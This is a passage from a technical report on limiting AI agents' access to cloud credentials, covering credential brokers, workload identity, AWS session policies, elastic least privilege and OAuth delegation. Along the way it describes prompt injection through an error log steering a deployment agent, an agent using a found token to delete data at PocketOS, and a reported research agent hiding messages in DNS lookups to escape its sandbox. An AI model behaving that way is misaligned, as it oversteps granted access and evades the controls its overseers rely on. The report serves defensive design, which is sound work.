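2. Anthropic issues a signed token that is valid for 10 minutes. It names the customer's organisation, the agent and the intended recipient, AWS.
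3. AWS checks the token's signature, issuer, recipient, expiry time and subject, which is the field that names the organisation and agent.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.
5. Agent Proxy signs Claude's request with those credentials and sends it. Neither the token nor the credentials enter the sandbox.

The check on the subject is essential because another customer's token can pass the other four checks. Anthropic issues the tokens for all its Claude Tag customers, and all their AWS tokens name the same recipient. Without the subject check, the shop's trust policy could let another company's agent take on the shop's role. The minimum safe policy accepts any agent in the shop's own organisation, and the strictest accepts only named agents.

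The temporary credentials last an hour, according to a separate Anthropic page on AWS roles. When an administrator disconnects the role, Claude stops using it within about a minute, but credentials the proxy already holds remain valid until they expire. A customer who suspects a theft can revoke them earlier in AWS.

Companies can issue similar identities within their own infrastructure using SPIFFE, an open standard, and SPIRE, the software that implements it. The SPIRE server first verifies the machine, for example with a document from the cloud provider. A SPIRE helper on that machine then verifies the program requesting an identity. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), the helper gets information about the program from the operating system, Kubernetes or the container software, so the program does not need a password. *AI Identity* lists details SPIRE can check, including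 the program's user ID, Kubernetes account and container image fingerprint. A different program on the same machine therefore cannot get the deployment agent's identity just by requesting it.

SPIRE then issues the identity as either a certificate with a private key or a signed token. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can use it to impersonate the program.

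These checks identify the running program but not who controls it. A hijacked deployment agent has the same user ID, account and image as before, so SPIRE would still give it an identity. Commands the agent runs in its own container would probably pass the same checks. Anthropic's arrangement avoids exposing the resulting credential by making the exchange outside the sandbox. *Federating Trust Perimeters* notes that SPIFFE also leaves authorisation to other systems.

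Federation still depends on a long-lived key, the one Anthropic uses to sign its tokens. Anthropic has to protect that key, because a thief who copied it could presumably impersonate any customer's agent.

### Secrets generated on demand

Many databases require a username and password and cannot check a signed identity. For these databases, a secrets manager can create a temporary login for each task. HashiCorp's *Agentic runtime security* describes how Vault, the company's secrets manager, does this for agents.

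Suppose an agent needs to check whether the missing orders reached checkout's database. The database tool server proves its identity to Vault, which creates a database account with a new password, permission to read orders and a lifetime of ten minutes. The tool server then logs in and runs the query. Vault can extend the account's lifetime if the work takes longer. Otherwise it removes the account when the time runs out, so anyone who later finds the password in a log cannot use it.

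A simpler option is to keep one database account and change its password regularly. HashiCorp notes that several sessions may share the login, which makes it harder to trace an action to a particular session. Logins created on demand are easier to trace, but they require more database connections and depend on Vault being available. If an outage also takes down Vault, the agent cannot get a new login to diagnose the outage.

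Token lifetimes can be much shorter than ten minutes. Hartman proposes a broker that issues tokens lasting seconds to minutes and ties each one to the agent's cryptographic key. In Hartman's example, an agent receives a token that only lets it read AWS monitoring data and expires after 60 seconds. The agent has to make a new request before it can query a database.

Credential expiry limits what a thief can do later, but does little against an agent already misusing its access. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds. A hijacked agent can also keep requesting new credentials, and will receive them as long as its requests look permitted.

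### Closing the other routes

An agent that has no secrets of its own may still find one elsewhere, as the agent at PocketOS did. Tracekit Box therefore leaves common credential files, such as *.env and private keys, out of the agent's copy of the project. It also will not start if a project file contains a secret that its proxy holds. A forgotten token in a file with an ordinary name could still get through, because Tracekit Box would recognise neither the file nor the token. Hartman suggests planting fake credentials that raise an alert when anyone uses them. An agent that works through a broker has little legitimate reason to try a credential it has found.

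The sandbox must also block the metadata address, another source of cloud credentials. Tracekit Box refuses requests to this address even if the customer has added it to the list of allowed hosts. Maiti's network rules let the agents that audit the company's security reach Google Cloud's metadata address. Unless another control blocks this, those agents could get cloud credentials without using the credential proxy. A broker may need the metadata address to prove its own identity, which is another reason to run the broker outside the sandbox.

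Restricting outbound traffic limits where the agent can send data or try credentials it finds. It doesn't directly protect the broker's secrets, since the agent doesn't have them. The restriction has to cover DNS as well as web traffic. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by hiding messages in DNS lookups. Tracekit Box gives the sandbox no network card and looks up names on the host machine. It looks up a name missing from the allowed list only after its policy and a person have approved the connection, because the lookup itself could carry data out.

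A list of allowed hosts can restrict which cloud service an agent calls, but not whose account it reaches. Anthropic warns that addresses such as the one for Amazon's storage service in a given region serve every AWS customer. An agent with broad enough permissions could therefore copy the shop's data to an outsider's storage bucket at an approved address.

### The vault experiment

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. For each external service, the vault stores a connector, which records the service's address, its secret and how to attach that secret to a request. They ran code in the vault's sandbox with one connector at a time, either for GitHub or for FRED, a database of economic statistics.

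The test used 16 probes, each with an expected security outcome defined in advance. A positive control checked that the vault could log in to the intended service, since a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing. Negative controls checked that the secret did not go to other services. All 16 probes produced the expected outcome.

| What the code tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub without supplying a credential | GitHub recognised an authenticated user |
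| Look for secrets in environment variables and 12 usual file locations | No secrets found |
| Call three services that return whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's interface with the GitHub connector attached | OpenAI refused because authentication was missing |
| Request credentials from the AWS and Google metadata addresses | No response within six seconds |

However, the FRED connector failed because it was set up to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure, since no secret leaked. Storing all secrets in one place does not ensure that each connector is set up correctly.

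The failure also weakens part of the security evidence. FRED's reply does not show whether the vault sent the key in the wrong place or did not send it at all. That no other service's reply contained the FRED key is therefore weaker evidence than the same result for the GitHub token, which the vault was shown to have used.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample is too small to estimate how often the vault would fail. They did not test redirects, in which an approved service sends the request on to another address, or the theft of tokens during renewal. They also did not run an established prompt injection test against an agent that uses the vault. Ghosh's tests of Tracekit Box are similarly limited because they also come from the developer. Tracekit Box passed all 13 end-to-end checks, including one in which the proxy blocked a secret in the wrong header.

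Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, using their own judgement rather than measurements, and multiplied the two ratings for a maximum score of 25.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Secret sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
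| Secret found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The score for an over-privileged connector falls only from 20 to 15, leaving it the highest of the eight scores. The vault hides a token without reducing what the token permits, so if the GitHub token can delete repositories, an agent using the connector can too. The score for prompt injection falls by about half, but the experiment did not include an attack on an agent, so it provides little support for that figure.

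### Risks that remain

A broker would not stop the attack on checkout through its error log. The deployment agent would request version 35. After confirming that the agent may update checkout, the broker would add the token and send the request. The shop would have to narrow the permissions behind the connection to prevent this.

An agent behind a broker can still be a confused deputy. Anthropic warns that anyone in a Slack channel can use the channel's connected accounts through Claude, regardless of their own permissions.

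Replies can contain secrets that the broker does not recognise. If the coordinating agent reads a Terraform state file through the broker, the broker can remove its own token but not the database password in the file, because it has never held that password. Cloud services can also issue new credentials in their replies. Anthropic's connection test for AWS roles allows requests to the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. Anthropic tells administrators to remove that permission after the test, because if the role is allowed to take on another role, the second role's credentials arrive in the sandbox in readable form.

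For Google Cloud, Anthropic offers a setting that blocks requests likely to return or create credentials. It covers dozens of services, including Secret Manager, Cloud Build and Google Kubernetes Engine. An agent that manages clusters through Kubernetes Engine could not work with the setting on, so the customer would have to turn it off for that connection and rely on Google's own permissions.

A broker is also a valuable target, because it holds many secrets and can read every request and reply. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this problem in routers that pass agents' requests to language models. A router handles all the text unencrypted, and the agent cannot tell whether the router has replaced the model's reply. An attacker who controlled such a router could therefore insert a command for the agent to run.

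Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used router of this type, in March 2026. Hartman reports that the attackers collected cloud credentials, model keys and database passwords affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities, and attributes the scale to LiteLLM's concentration of long-lived credentials. To limit such losses, Hartman proposes a broker with two parts. One part approves or rejects requests but holds no secrets, and the other issues credentials but acts only on signed approvals. An attacker who took over only the first part would get no stored secrets, but could presumably still approve harmful requests.

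The broker can also become a confused deputy. Suppose the shop's broker serves both a staging agent and the deployment agent, and accepts whatever agent name a request contains. The staging agent could give the deployment agent's name, and the broker would attach the production token. To guard against this, Agyn takes the agent's identity from its certificate, and Tracekit Box gives each sandbox its own proxy.

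## Limiting what an agent may do in a cloud account

To limit the damage from a mistaken or hijacked agent, a company has to narrow the permissions behind a credential broker's connections, because the broker does not do this itself. The company first has to decide whose permissions the agent uses.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An infrastructure agent can act under an engineer's identity, under a service account that several programs share, or under an identity of its own.

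| Identity | What the agent can do | What the audit log shows after a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Everything the engineer can do | The engineer's identity, whoever acted |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The account, but not which program used it |
| The agent's own | Whatever the company grants this agent | The agent, and the engineer who asked only if the system passes that on |

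An agent on an engineer's laptop usually uses the engineer's login. In its guidance on connecting agents through MCP, AWS warns that developers often give agents administrator credentials or production roles. Companies can give engineers such broad permissions partly because engineers recognise production resources and think before deleting them. The agent gets the same permissions without that judgement and can make thousands of requests in seconds.

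The MCP servers that AWS runs itself add a marker to every request they make for an agent. A policy can check for this marker, so the shop could let an engineer delete stored files by hand but block the same deletion through the agent. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the MCP server as well as the engineer's role if the shop has turned on logging of "data events".

Only requests sent through an MCP server carry the marker. If the agent opens a shell and runs AWS's command-line program with the engineer's credentials, the request has no marker, so the deletion goes through and the log entry looks like one of the engineer's own commands. AWS therefore suggests removing shell access from agents that can work entirely through MCP servers, and keeping the underlying role's permissions narrow in any case.

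A shared service account needs every permission that any of its programs needs. If ten programs share an account and each uses a different database, every program can reach all ten databases. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* describes service accounts as suited to programs with predictable behaviour, whereas agents choose their tools as they work.

Google Cloud offers agents their own identities, which follow the SPIFFE standard. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, each agent receives a 24-hour certificate that Google renews automatically. The agent's access tokens for Google Cloud work only with that certificate. Developers cannot create long-lived keys for the identity. When the agent acts for a user, the log records both the agent and the user.

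Google ties an agent's identity to the resource that hosts it. If the shop deletes its deployment agent and installs a replacement with the same name and code, the replacement has a new identity and none of the old permissions. A faulty agent reinstalled during an outage would therefore be unable to help until an administrator granted the permissions again. The old grants also stay in the shop's policies until someone removes them.

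Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, runs each agent under a role that the customer chooses. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents at its re:Invent 2026 conference. According to a guide by the security company Silverfort, an agent on Microsoft Azure can act as the user, the person who built it and itself within a single conversation. An investigator would have to establish which identity applied to each action.

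Giving an agent its own identity does not show who asked it to act. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and least privilege among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

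AWS provides a field for this purpose, called the source identity. A program can set this field when it takes on a role, and nobody can change it afterwards, even if the session takes on another role. The shop could put the engineer's name there, so the log connects the rollback to both the deployment agent's role and the engineer. The shop would still need to check that this engineer may roll back checkout, or the agent could become a confused deputy.

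### How AWS combines policies

On AWS, several policies together determine what a session can do. The shop might set them up as follows.

| Policy | Who sets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation limits | The central security team, for whole accounts | Everything except turning off the audit log |
| Permissions boundary | The security team, for one role | Reading and changing container services |
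| Role policy | The team that runs the agent | Reading and updating ten production services |
| Session policy | The program that starts the session | Reading and updating checkout |

In the usual case, the session can do only what all four policies allow, minus any explicit denials:

*session's permissions = (organisation limits ∩ boundary ∩ role policy ∩ session policy) − explicit denials*

A session policy can only narrow a role's permissions. In the shop example, the session can read and update checkout. It could not delete a database even if the session policy listed that action, because the role policy does not allow it.

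The boundary and the session policy are optional, and leaving one out removes that limit. AWS's sample code has the agent's own program request a restricted session for each tool, which limits the damage from a mistaken tool call. However, if a hijacked agent can run commands with that program's credentials, it can request another session without a session policy and get everything the role allows. A broker outside the agent's sandbox should therefore request the sessions.

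A resource policy is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may use it. Resource policies are an exception to the usual rule because, within one account, they can grant access that the role policy neither allows nor denies, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. Whether the boundary and session policy still limit that access depends on how the resource policy identifies the caller (AWS, 2025).

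| The bucket's policy grants access to | Do the boundary and session policy still limit it? |
|---|---|
| The role | Yes |
| One session of the role, by name | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that selects the role | No |

Organisation limits and explicit denials apply in all three cases.

Suppose a backup job and the deployment agent use the same role, and a bucket's policy lets the role's "nightly-backup" session read customer records. The program that requests a session chooses its name. If the deployment agent's session had that name, the agent could read the records, even though neither the role policy nor the session policy mentions the bucket. The shop can prevent this by explicitly denying, in the session policy, everything the task does not need.

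### A 15-minute session for one rollback

Suppose the shop runs checkout on Amazon Elastic Container Service (ECS) instead of Kubernetes, so that AWS checks each request against these policies. ECS starts containers from a numbered description called a task definition, which lists the program to run and its settings. Revision 41 specifies version 41 of checkout. To roll back to that version, the agent calls *UpdateService* with revision 41.

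The broker assumes the role for 15 minutes and attaches the session policy below. The strings starting with "arn" are AWS's full names for resources, and the account number is a placeholder.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadStatus",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ecs:DescribeServices",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ecs:eu-west-1:111122223333:service/production/checkout"
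    },
    {
      "Sid": "RollBack",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ecs:UpdateService",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ecs:eu-west-1:111122223333:service/production/checkout"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyOtherActions",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": ["ecs:DescribeServices", "ecs:UpdateService"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The third statement denies every action except the two it lists, so a resource policy can't grant the agent any others. ECS has no resource policies, according to AWS's *How Amazon Elastic Container Service works with IAM*, so none can widen the first two statements.

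| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's status | Allowed | The first statement allows it, as does the role |
| Update checkout to revision 41 | Allowed | The second statement allows it, as does the role |
| Update payments to its previous revision | Refused | The role allows it, but no statement in the session policy does |
| Delete checkout | Refused | The third statement denies it |

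The policy does not yet restrict which revision the agent can deploy, so the attacker who planted text in the error log could still get it to deploy revision 35, which has the security flaw. The attacker might also be able to replace checkout with another program that has a task definition in the same account.

AWS does allow a policy to fix the version. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Elastic Container Service* lists the details of a request that a policy can check, and these include the task definition. The shop can add this condition to the second statement:

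```json
"Condition": {
  "ArnEquals": {
    "ecs:task-definition": "arn:aws:ecs:eu-west-1:111122223333:task-definition/checkout:41"
  }
}
```

AWS now rejects requests that name revision 35 of checkout's task definition. It also rejects requests that name the task definition without a revision number, because it then checks the latest revision, 42.

The revision number in the condition needs a reliable source. If the broker copies it from the coordinating agent's message, an attacker who has misled that agent can get 35 written into the policy. The broker could instead check the shop's deployment records to see which revision ran before 42.

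Even with the revision fixed, an attacker can do harm through the same operation. AWS's *UpdateService* lists more than twenty settings that one request can change, and a policy can check only some of them.

| Setting | Can a policy check it? | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of running copies | No | Set it to zero, which takes checkout offline |
| Security groups (firewall rules) | No | Switch to a group that cuts checkout off or exposes it |
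| Period in which ECS ignores failed health checks | No | Set it to 68 years, so that ECS keeps broken copies running |
| Subnets (sections of the network) | Yes | Move checkout to another part of the network |
| Remote command access | Yes | Open checkout's containers to anyone with permission to run commands in them |

The policy would allow an attacker to request revision 41 and zero copies in a single call. To prevent that, the shop needs either a check outside IAM that inspects the whole request or a tool that accepts only a service and a version and fills in the rest.

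Revision 41 may not always run the same code either. Task definitions often refer to a program's image (its packaged files) by a tag such as "checkout:v41". Someone with write access to the image store can usually move that tag to a different image, and ECS fetches whatever image the tag points to when it starts new containers. An attacker who had replaced the image could wait for a legitimate rollback to deploy it. The agent's session gives no access to the image store, so an attacker could not do this by manipulating the agent alone. The shop can prevent the attack by referring to the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, instead of a tag.

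The policy also omits permission to read task definitions, which might help the agent compare revisions 41 and 42. AWS does not let a policy limit that permission to one service, so granting it would let the agent read every task definition in the account, including any passwords in them.

### Finding out which permissions a task needs

The rollback needs only two documented operations, so its policy was easy to write. For an agent with a wider job, such as diagnosing outages, the shop could work out which permissions are needed by studying past access logs, analysing the agent's code and policies, or trying the work with few permissions and seeing what fails. All three methods can lead to the wrong permissions for rare tasks, including emergencies.

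A review can use access logs to find and remove permissions an agent hasn't used, but it may also remove permissions the agent rarely needs. Suppose the shop needs to move checkout to another region about once a year, at unpredictable times. The chance that a 90-day log contains no such move is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. The review would probably remove the permission to move checkout, and the agent would lack it in the next regional outage.

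Logs can also make a permission look necessary when it is not. In ToolPrivBench, agents often used a powerful tool where a limited one would have worked, and a log of those runs would record the powerful tool as part of the job. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the owner review a permission the agent uses repeatedly, rather than take repeated use as proof that the agent should hold it permanently. Conversely, a permission in use can look unused if the organization has not turned on data events, because CloudTrail then omits the requests that AWS's own MCP servers make for agents.

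AWS notes that analysing an agent's code shows which tools are available but not which ones the agent will use or how. Permissions that cover everything the tools could do are usually too broad. They can also be too narrow in an emergency, because the repair may require a step that nobody has written a tool for.

A trial run starts with few permissions and adds one whenever AWS refuses a request that the task needs. The result depends on how closely the trial resembles production. For example, AWS lists *iam:PassRole*, the permission to hand a role to a service, as one that *UpdateService* can require. If checkout needs it in production but not in staging, the trial will not reveal it, and the real rollback will fail. One successful trial also does not reveal every permission an agent may request, because the agent may take a different route on each run and unforeseen outages are difficult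 to rehearse.

AWS suggests that a company assume an agent will use every permission it has, and decide whether the possible damage would be acceptable. This sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions even when the company does not know exactly what the agent needs, but it may leave the agent unable to act in an emergency. The company could keep emergency permissions in a separate role, require an engineer's approval to use it, and practise using it from time to time.

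Developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains tools and seldom remove them, so an agent that began with read-only access can end up with permission to delete resources in several services. AWS recommends reviewing agents' roles every quarter.

### Expiry and revocation

The shortest session AWS offers lasts 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. If a rollback takes two minutes, a hijacked agent can use the same permissions for another 13 minutes.

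AWS checks the permissions behind a session's temporary credentials at every request, so an administrator can end the session early by denying those permissions. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that the credentials themselves remain valid until they expire, so the administrator cannot cancel them.

The simplest way to cut off an agent's access is to revoke all active sessions of the role it uses. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how this adds a policy to the role that denies every action to sessions started before a cut-off time. The cut-off is set about 30 seconds after the revocation, to allow time for the policy to reach all of AWS's systems. Revocation affects everyone using the role, so it could interrupt another agent's rollback of a different service.

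An administrator can stop a single session by denying requests that carry its name or source identity. The source identity is more reliable because a session can get a new name by assuming another role. AWS warns that such policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect.

Revoking a role's sessions blocks only those that began before the cut-off, so an agent that can still request the role will soon have working credentials again. The administrator also has to stop the agent or prevent it from requesting the role. Removing permissions from the role policy may not be enough, because a resource policy can still grant access. An explicit denial overrides permissions granted by either policy.

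Agents can do a great deal of damage before a person reacts. Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after the first harmful request, an engineer revokes the session immediately, and the denial takes another 30 seconds to take effect. At ten requests per second, the agent makes 900 requests in those 90 seconds. At PocketOS, a single request was enough to do serious damage. Revoking the session also doesn't stop an update that ECS has already accepted, because ECS replaces the containers itself.

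To limit the damage during a session, the company needs narrow permissions or a delay before the operation becomes final, like the one Railway now applies to deletions.

### Elastic least privilege

A fixed role gives an agent the same permissions whether it is reading a log or repairing an outage. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, in which the agent's authority expands for a task and contracts afterwards. They illustrate it with a short simulation but have not tested it experimentally.

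The scheme has five parts:

- The **baseline** is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds.
- The **envelope** contains everything the agent may request without a change of policy by its owner.
- The **ceiling** lists operations and combinations that the system always refuses.
- A **lease** grants an extra permission for a limited time.
- The **budget** pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills steadily.

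The component that issues credentials enforces all five, whatever the model does. It also shows the agent how much of its budget each permission would use and lets the agent return a permission early to save budget.

Charging for access is an older idea. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community proposed giving employees tokens to spend on risky access, and later designs gave people budgets. Their designers worried that constantly deciding what access was worth would burden people. An agent can make these decisions without getting tired, but it does not fear an audit as an employee might. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore cut off its extra permissions when the budget runs out.

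A permission's score depends partly on its power, with a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The score also rises as the session gets closer to having a forbidden combination of properties. The main forbidden combination, which follows Meta's Rule of Two, is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can change state or communicate externally. If φ is the share of these properties that the session has, the score is multiplied by 1/(1−φ).

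| Properties in the session | φ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 |
| Three | 1 | None, because the formula would divide by zero |

The system checks the ceiling before it calculates the cost, so it refuses any request that would add the third property to the other two, regardless of the budget.

Suppose the deployment agent's baseline lets it read checkout's log, which contains text from customers, so the session has one property, untrusted input. Permission to update checkout adds a second property, the ability to change state, which raises the multiplier to 3. Writing has a weight of 3, so the permission uses 9 units per minute. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute, and a write lease lasts up to 20 minutes. Keeping the permission for the full 20 minutes uses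 180 units, while returning it after five minutes uses 45.

Now suppose the agent reads customers' orders to confirm that payments are failing before it requests the update. The session then has untrusted input and sensitive data, so the ceiling blocks the update. Giving up access to the orders does not help, because the session keeps both properties until the system discards the agent's context. An engineer would have to approve an exception, or a trusted process would have to pass a cleaned summary to a separate session. Blocking the update makes sense as a defense against an attacker, but it could delay a correct rollback during an outage.

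Repeated requests also use up the agent's budget faster. In the example, each earlier request adds as much as 25% to the amount deducted for a new one, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. The surcharge is meant to slow an agent that a planted instruction has sent into a loop, but it would also slow an agent that had made several failed attempts to repair checkout. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. When the agent doesn't have enough budget left for a permission, the request goes to the agent's owner, who can approve more.

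In the simulation, a coding agent works on GitHub. During an ordinary task, it reads code, requests write access only when it has a fix, and returns both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units of its budget, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start. In the attack scenario, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each before the budget runs out, but the ceiling blocks both attempts to publish.

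Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers and the agent's behaviour, so the simulation shows how the rules would work, but not whether real agents would economise. The later test of privilege labels on ToolPrivBench did not include leases, a budget or a ceiling.

The budget limits how long an agent holds extra authority, but not how much harm it does in that time. An agent that holds an administrative permission for nine seconds (0.15 minutes) at the highest multiplier uses 9 × 3 × 0.15, or about 4, of its 600 units. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using the ceiling to forbid irreversible operations, or requiring approval for each one.

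Just-in-time approval is the more established alternative to a fixed role. The agent starts with few permissions and requests more for a limited time, and a person or a rule approves or denies each request. AWS has a similar arrangement for companies whose products need access to a customer's account. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, that access ends after an approved period, and the customer can end it sooner.

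| | Fixed role | Just-in-time approval | Elastic least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority between tasks | Everything in the role | Little or none | The baseline |
| How the agent gets more | Someone changes the role | A person or rule decides on each request | Automatically, within the envelope, ceiling and budget |
| Unused authority | Remains | Remains until it expires | Costs budget until the agent returns it or the lease ends |
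| Likely trouble in an outage | The role lacks a rare permission | Nobody is available to approve | The ceiling or budget blocks a needed repair |
| Extra work for the company | Regular reviews | Answering requests | Labelling every permission and setting its cost |

Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but such a high rate suggests that approval filters out little. With elastic least privilege, users would see fewer prompts. In the simulated attack, the owner receives one request covering 22 private repositories, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

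For a single planned rollback, the 15-minute session is already narrow, and a budget would add little. The elastic scheme would be more useful for an agent that diagnoses varied faults and whose access needs are hard to predict. The scheme would be hard to build on AWS sessions alone, because the longest administrative lease in the example is 6 minutes and 40 seconds, less than half of AWS's minimum session length. The shop would need a broker that can withdraw access sooner.

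The scheme also works only if every credential the agent can reach comes from the component that keeps the budget. Using a token like the one the agent found at PocketOS would not draw on the budget, and the token would have no lease.

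## Delegating a task between agents without passing secrets

A 15-minute session limits what one agent can do, but the checkout rollback involves two. The coordinating agent decides to roll back, and the deployment agent carries it out. Putting a production token in the message between them would copy the token into both models' contexts, though it would be the easiest way to hand over the job. The coordinating agent, which reads logs that customers can influence, could then use the token too.

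Delegation means giving another agent authority to carry out part of a task. The delegating agent can describe the task in its message, and the receiving agent can get the authority separately.

### The task message

Suppose an engineer called Maria asks the coordinating agent to repair checkout. The coordinating agent sends the deployment agent this message:

```json
{
  "task_id": "task-7431",
  "requested_by": "maria@shop.example",
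  "assigned_to": "deployment-agent",
  "action": "roll_back",
  "resource": "production/checkout",
  "to_version": 41,
  "constraints": {
    "from_version": 42,
    "max_calls": 1
  },
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T14:30:00Z",
  "connection": "production-cluster"
}
```

Someone who intercepts this message learns that checkout has a problem but gains no access to it. The *from_version* field covers the case where an engineer has already released version 43 by the time the deployment agent acts.

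The shop needs two services to turn the message into a rollback. An authorization server decides who gets which credentials. A release service in front of the cluster accepts only a service name and a version, and fills in the rest of the request itself.

1. The coordinating agent registers the task with the authorization server, which checks that Maria may roll back checkout and stores the fields.
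2. The coordinating agent sends the message.
3. The deployment agent authenticates to the authorization server as itself, using its workload identity, and gives the task identifier.
4. The server finds the stored task and confirms that it belongs to this agent, is still open and has not expired. It then issues a credential for one rollback of checkout to version 41.
5. The release service checks the credential and that version 42 is still live, carries out the rollback and tells the server to close the task.

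The server relies on its own stored copy of the task, so nobody gains authority by altering the message in transit. A thief who copies the task identifier cannot use it without the deployment agent's identity. If a junior developer asks to roll back payments, the request fails at step 1 because the server checks the developer's rights, not the agent's. As with a session policy, the server should check the version against the shop's deployment records.

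Many agent systems lack the authentication in step 3. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which authenticated its callers. According to the paper, agents using A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, also declare their own identities, and nothing verifies those identities.

Closing the task matters because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a token may still be valid after the task is complete. They also note that the same call may be right as a task's first step but wrong as its fiftieth.

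The *connection* field contains the name of a credential. The name is safe to pass on if the deployment agent can only ask a broker to use that credential, but not if the agent's role can also read stored secrets. For example, any receiver with permission to read the entry "prod/checkout/db-password" can use that name to look up the password. The shop therefore has to check the receiver's permissions before it treats a name as harmless.

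The deployment agent's model will probably follow a constraint written as prose, such as "do not touch any other service", but no program enforces it by checking the agent's requests against it. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential.

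The structured field `"max_calls": 1` limits the deployment agent only because the authorization server copies it into the credential and the release service counts the calls.

### OAuth token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes a standard extension that companies already using OAuth can use to do much of this. A program sends the authorization server one token and receives another that suits the next service.

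In the shop, the coordinating agent would hold a token that only lets it call the deployment agent on Maria's behalf. The deployment agent receives that token with the task and sends it to the authorization server as the *subject token*, which represents the person behind the request. It can add an *actor token*, which represents the agent that will act. The server checks both and issues a token for the release service with contents like these:

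```json
{
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "aud": "release-service",
  "scope": "checkout:rollback",
  "exp": 1796394600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "deployment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coordinating-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The *act* (actor) claim shows that the deployment agent is acting for Maria, and the *act* claim nested inside it shows that the coordinating agent acted for her earlier. Without an *act* claim, the token would identify only Maria to the release service, which the specification calls impersonation. A subject token can also contain a *may_act* claim that lists who may act for its subject, so the server can refuse an exchange requested by any other agent.

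The server can accept token exchanges without authenticating the program that requests them, but Jones and colleagues warn that a thief could then trade one stolen token for others. The deployment agent should therefore prove its own identity at every exchange.

A single request that names several permissions and several services produces a token with every permission at every service. Suppose the deployment agent needs to roll back the checkout service and view the payments service. If it asks for "roll back" and "view" at both services in one exchange, the resulting token also lets it roll back payments. Two separate exchanges avoid this.

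The specification suggests limiting the new token's scope but leaves the decision to the server. It also treats each exchange as a single event, so cancelling the original token does not necessarily cancel the new one.

### Does token exchange keep a record of the chain?

In the token exchange specification, Jones and colleagues describe nested *act* claims as a "history trail" that connects the original request to the current actor, and their example shows a token that has passed through two services. Prakash's criticism that token exchange produces a new token "with no record of the original authorization chain" is therefore wrong as a description of the specification.

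A sound criticism, close to Prakash's, is that the record is optional and weak. The authorization server decides whether to include actors at all. A service that receives the token must base its decision only on the main claims and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as for information only. The release service would therefore violate the standard if it refused a rollback because an untrusted agent appeared earlier in the chain.

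The specification also lacks common rules for building and checking a chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in June, proposes such rules. Each workflow gets an identifier that stays the same through every exchange. In the simpler "declared" version, recipients trust the authorization server's account of the chain. In the "verified" version, each agent also signs its own step, and every new token includes a cryptographic summary of the steps so far. An earlier draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), also found that existing specifications do not represent delegated actors consistently.

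*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes an attack that signing each delegation step would address. Someone with two genuine tokens could combine actors from both into a delegation chain that never happened, because nothing protects the steps individually. An authorization server normally signs the token as a whole, so the attacker would presumably also have to get a server to accept and sign the false chain.

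### Macaroons

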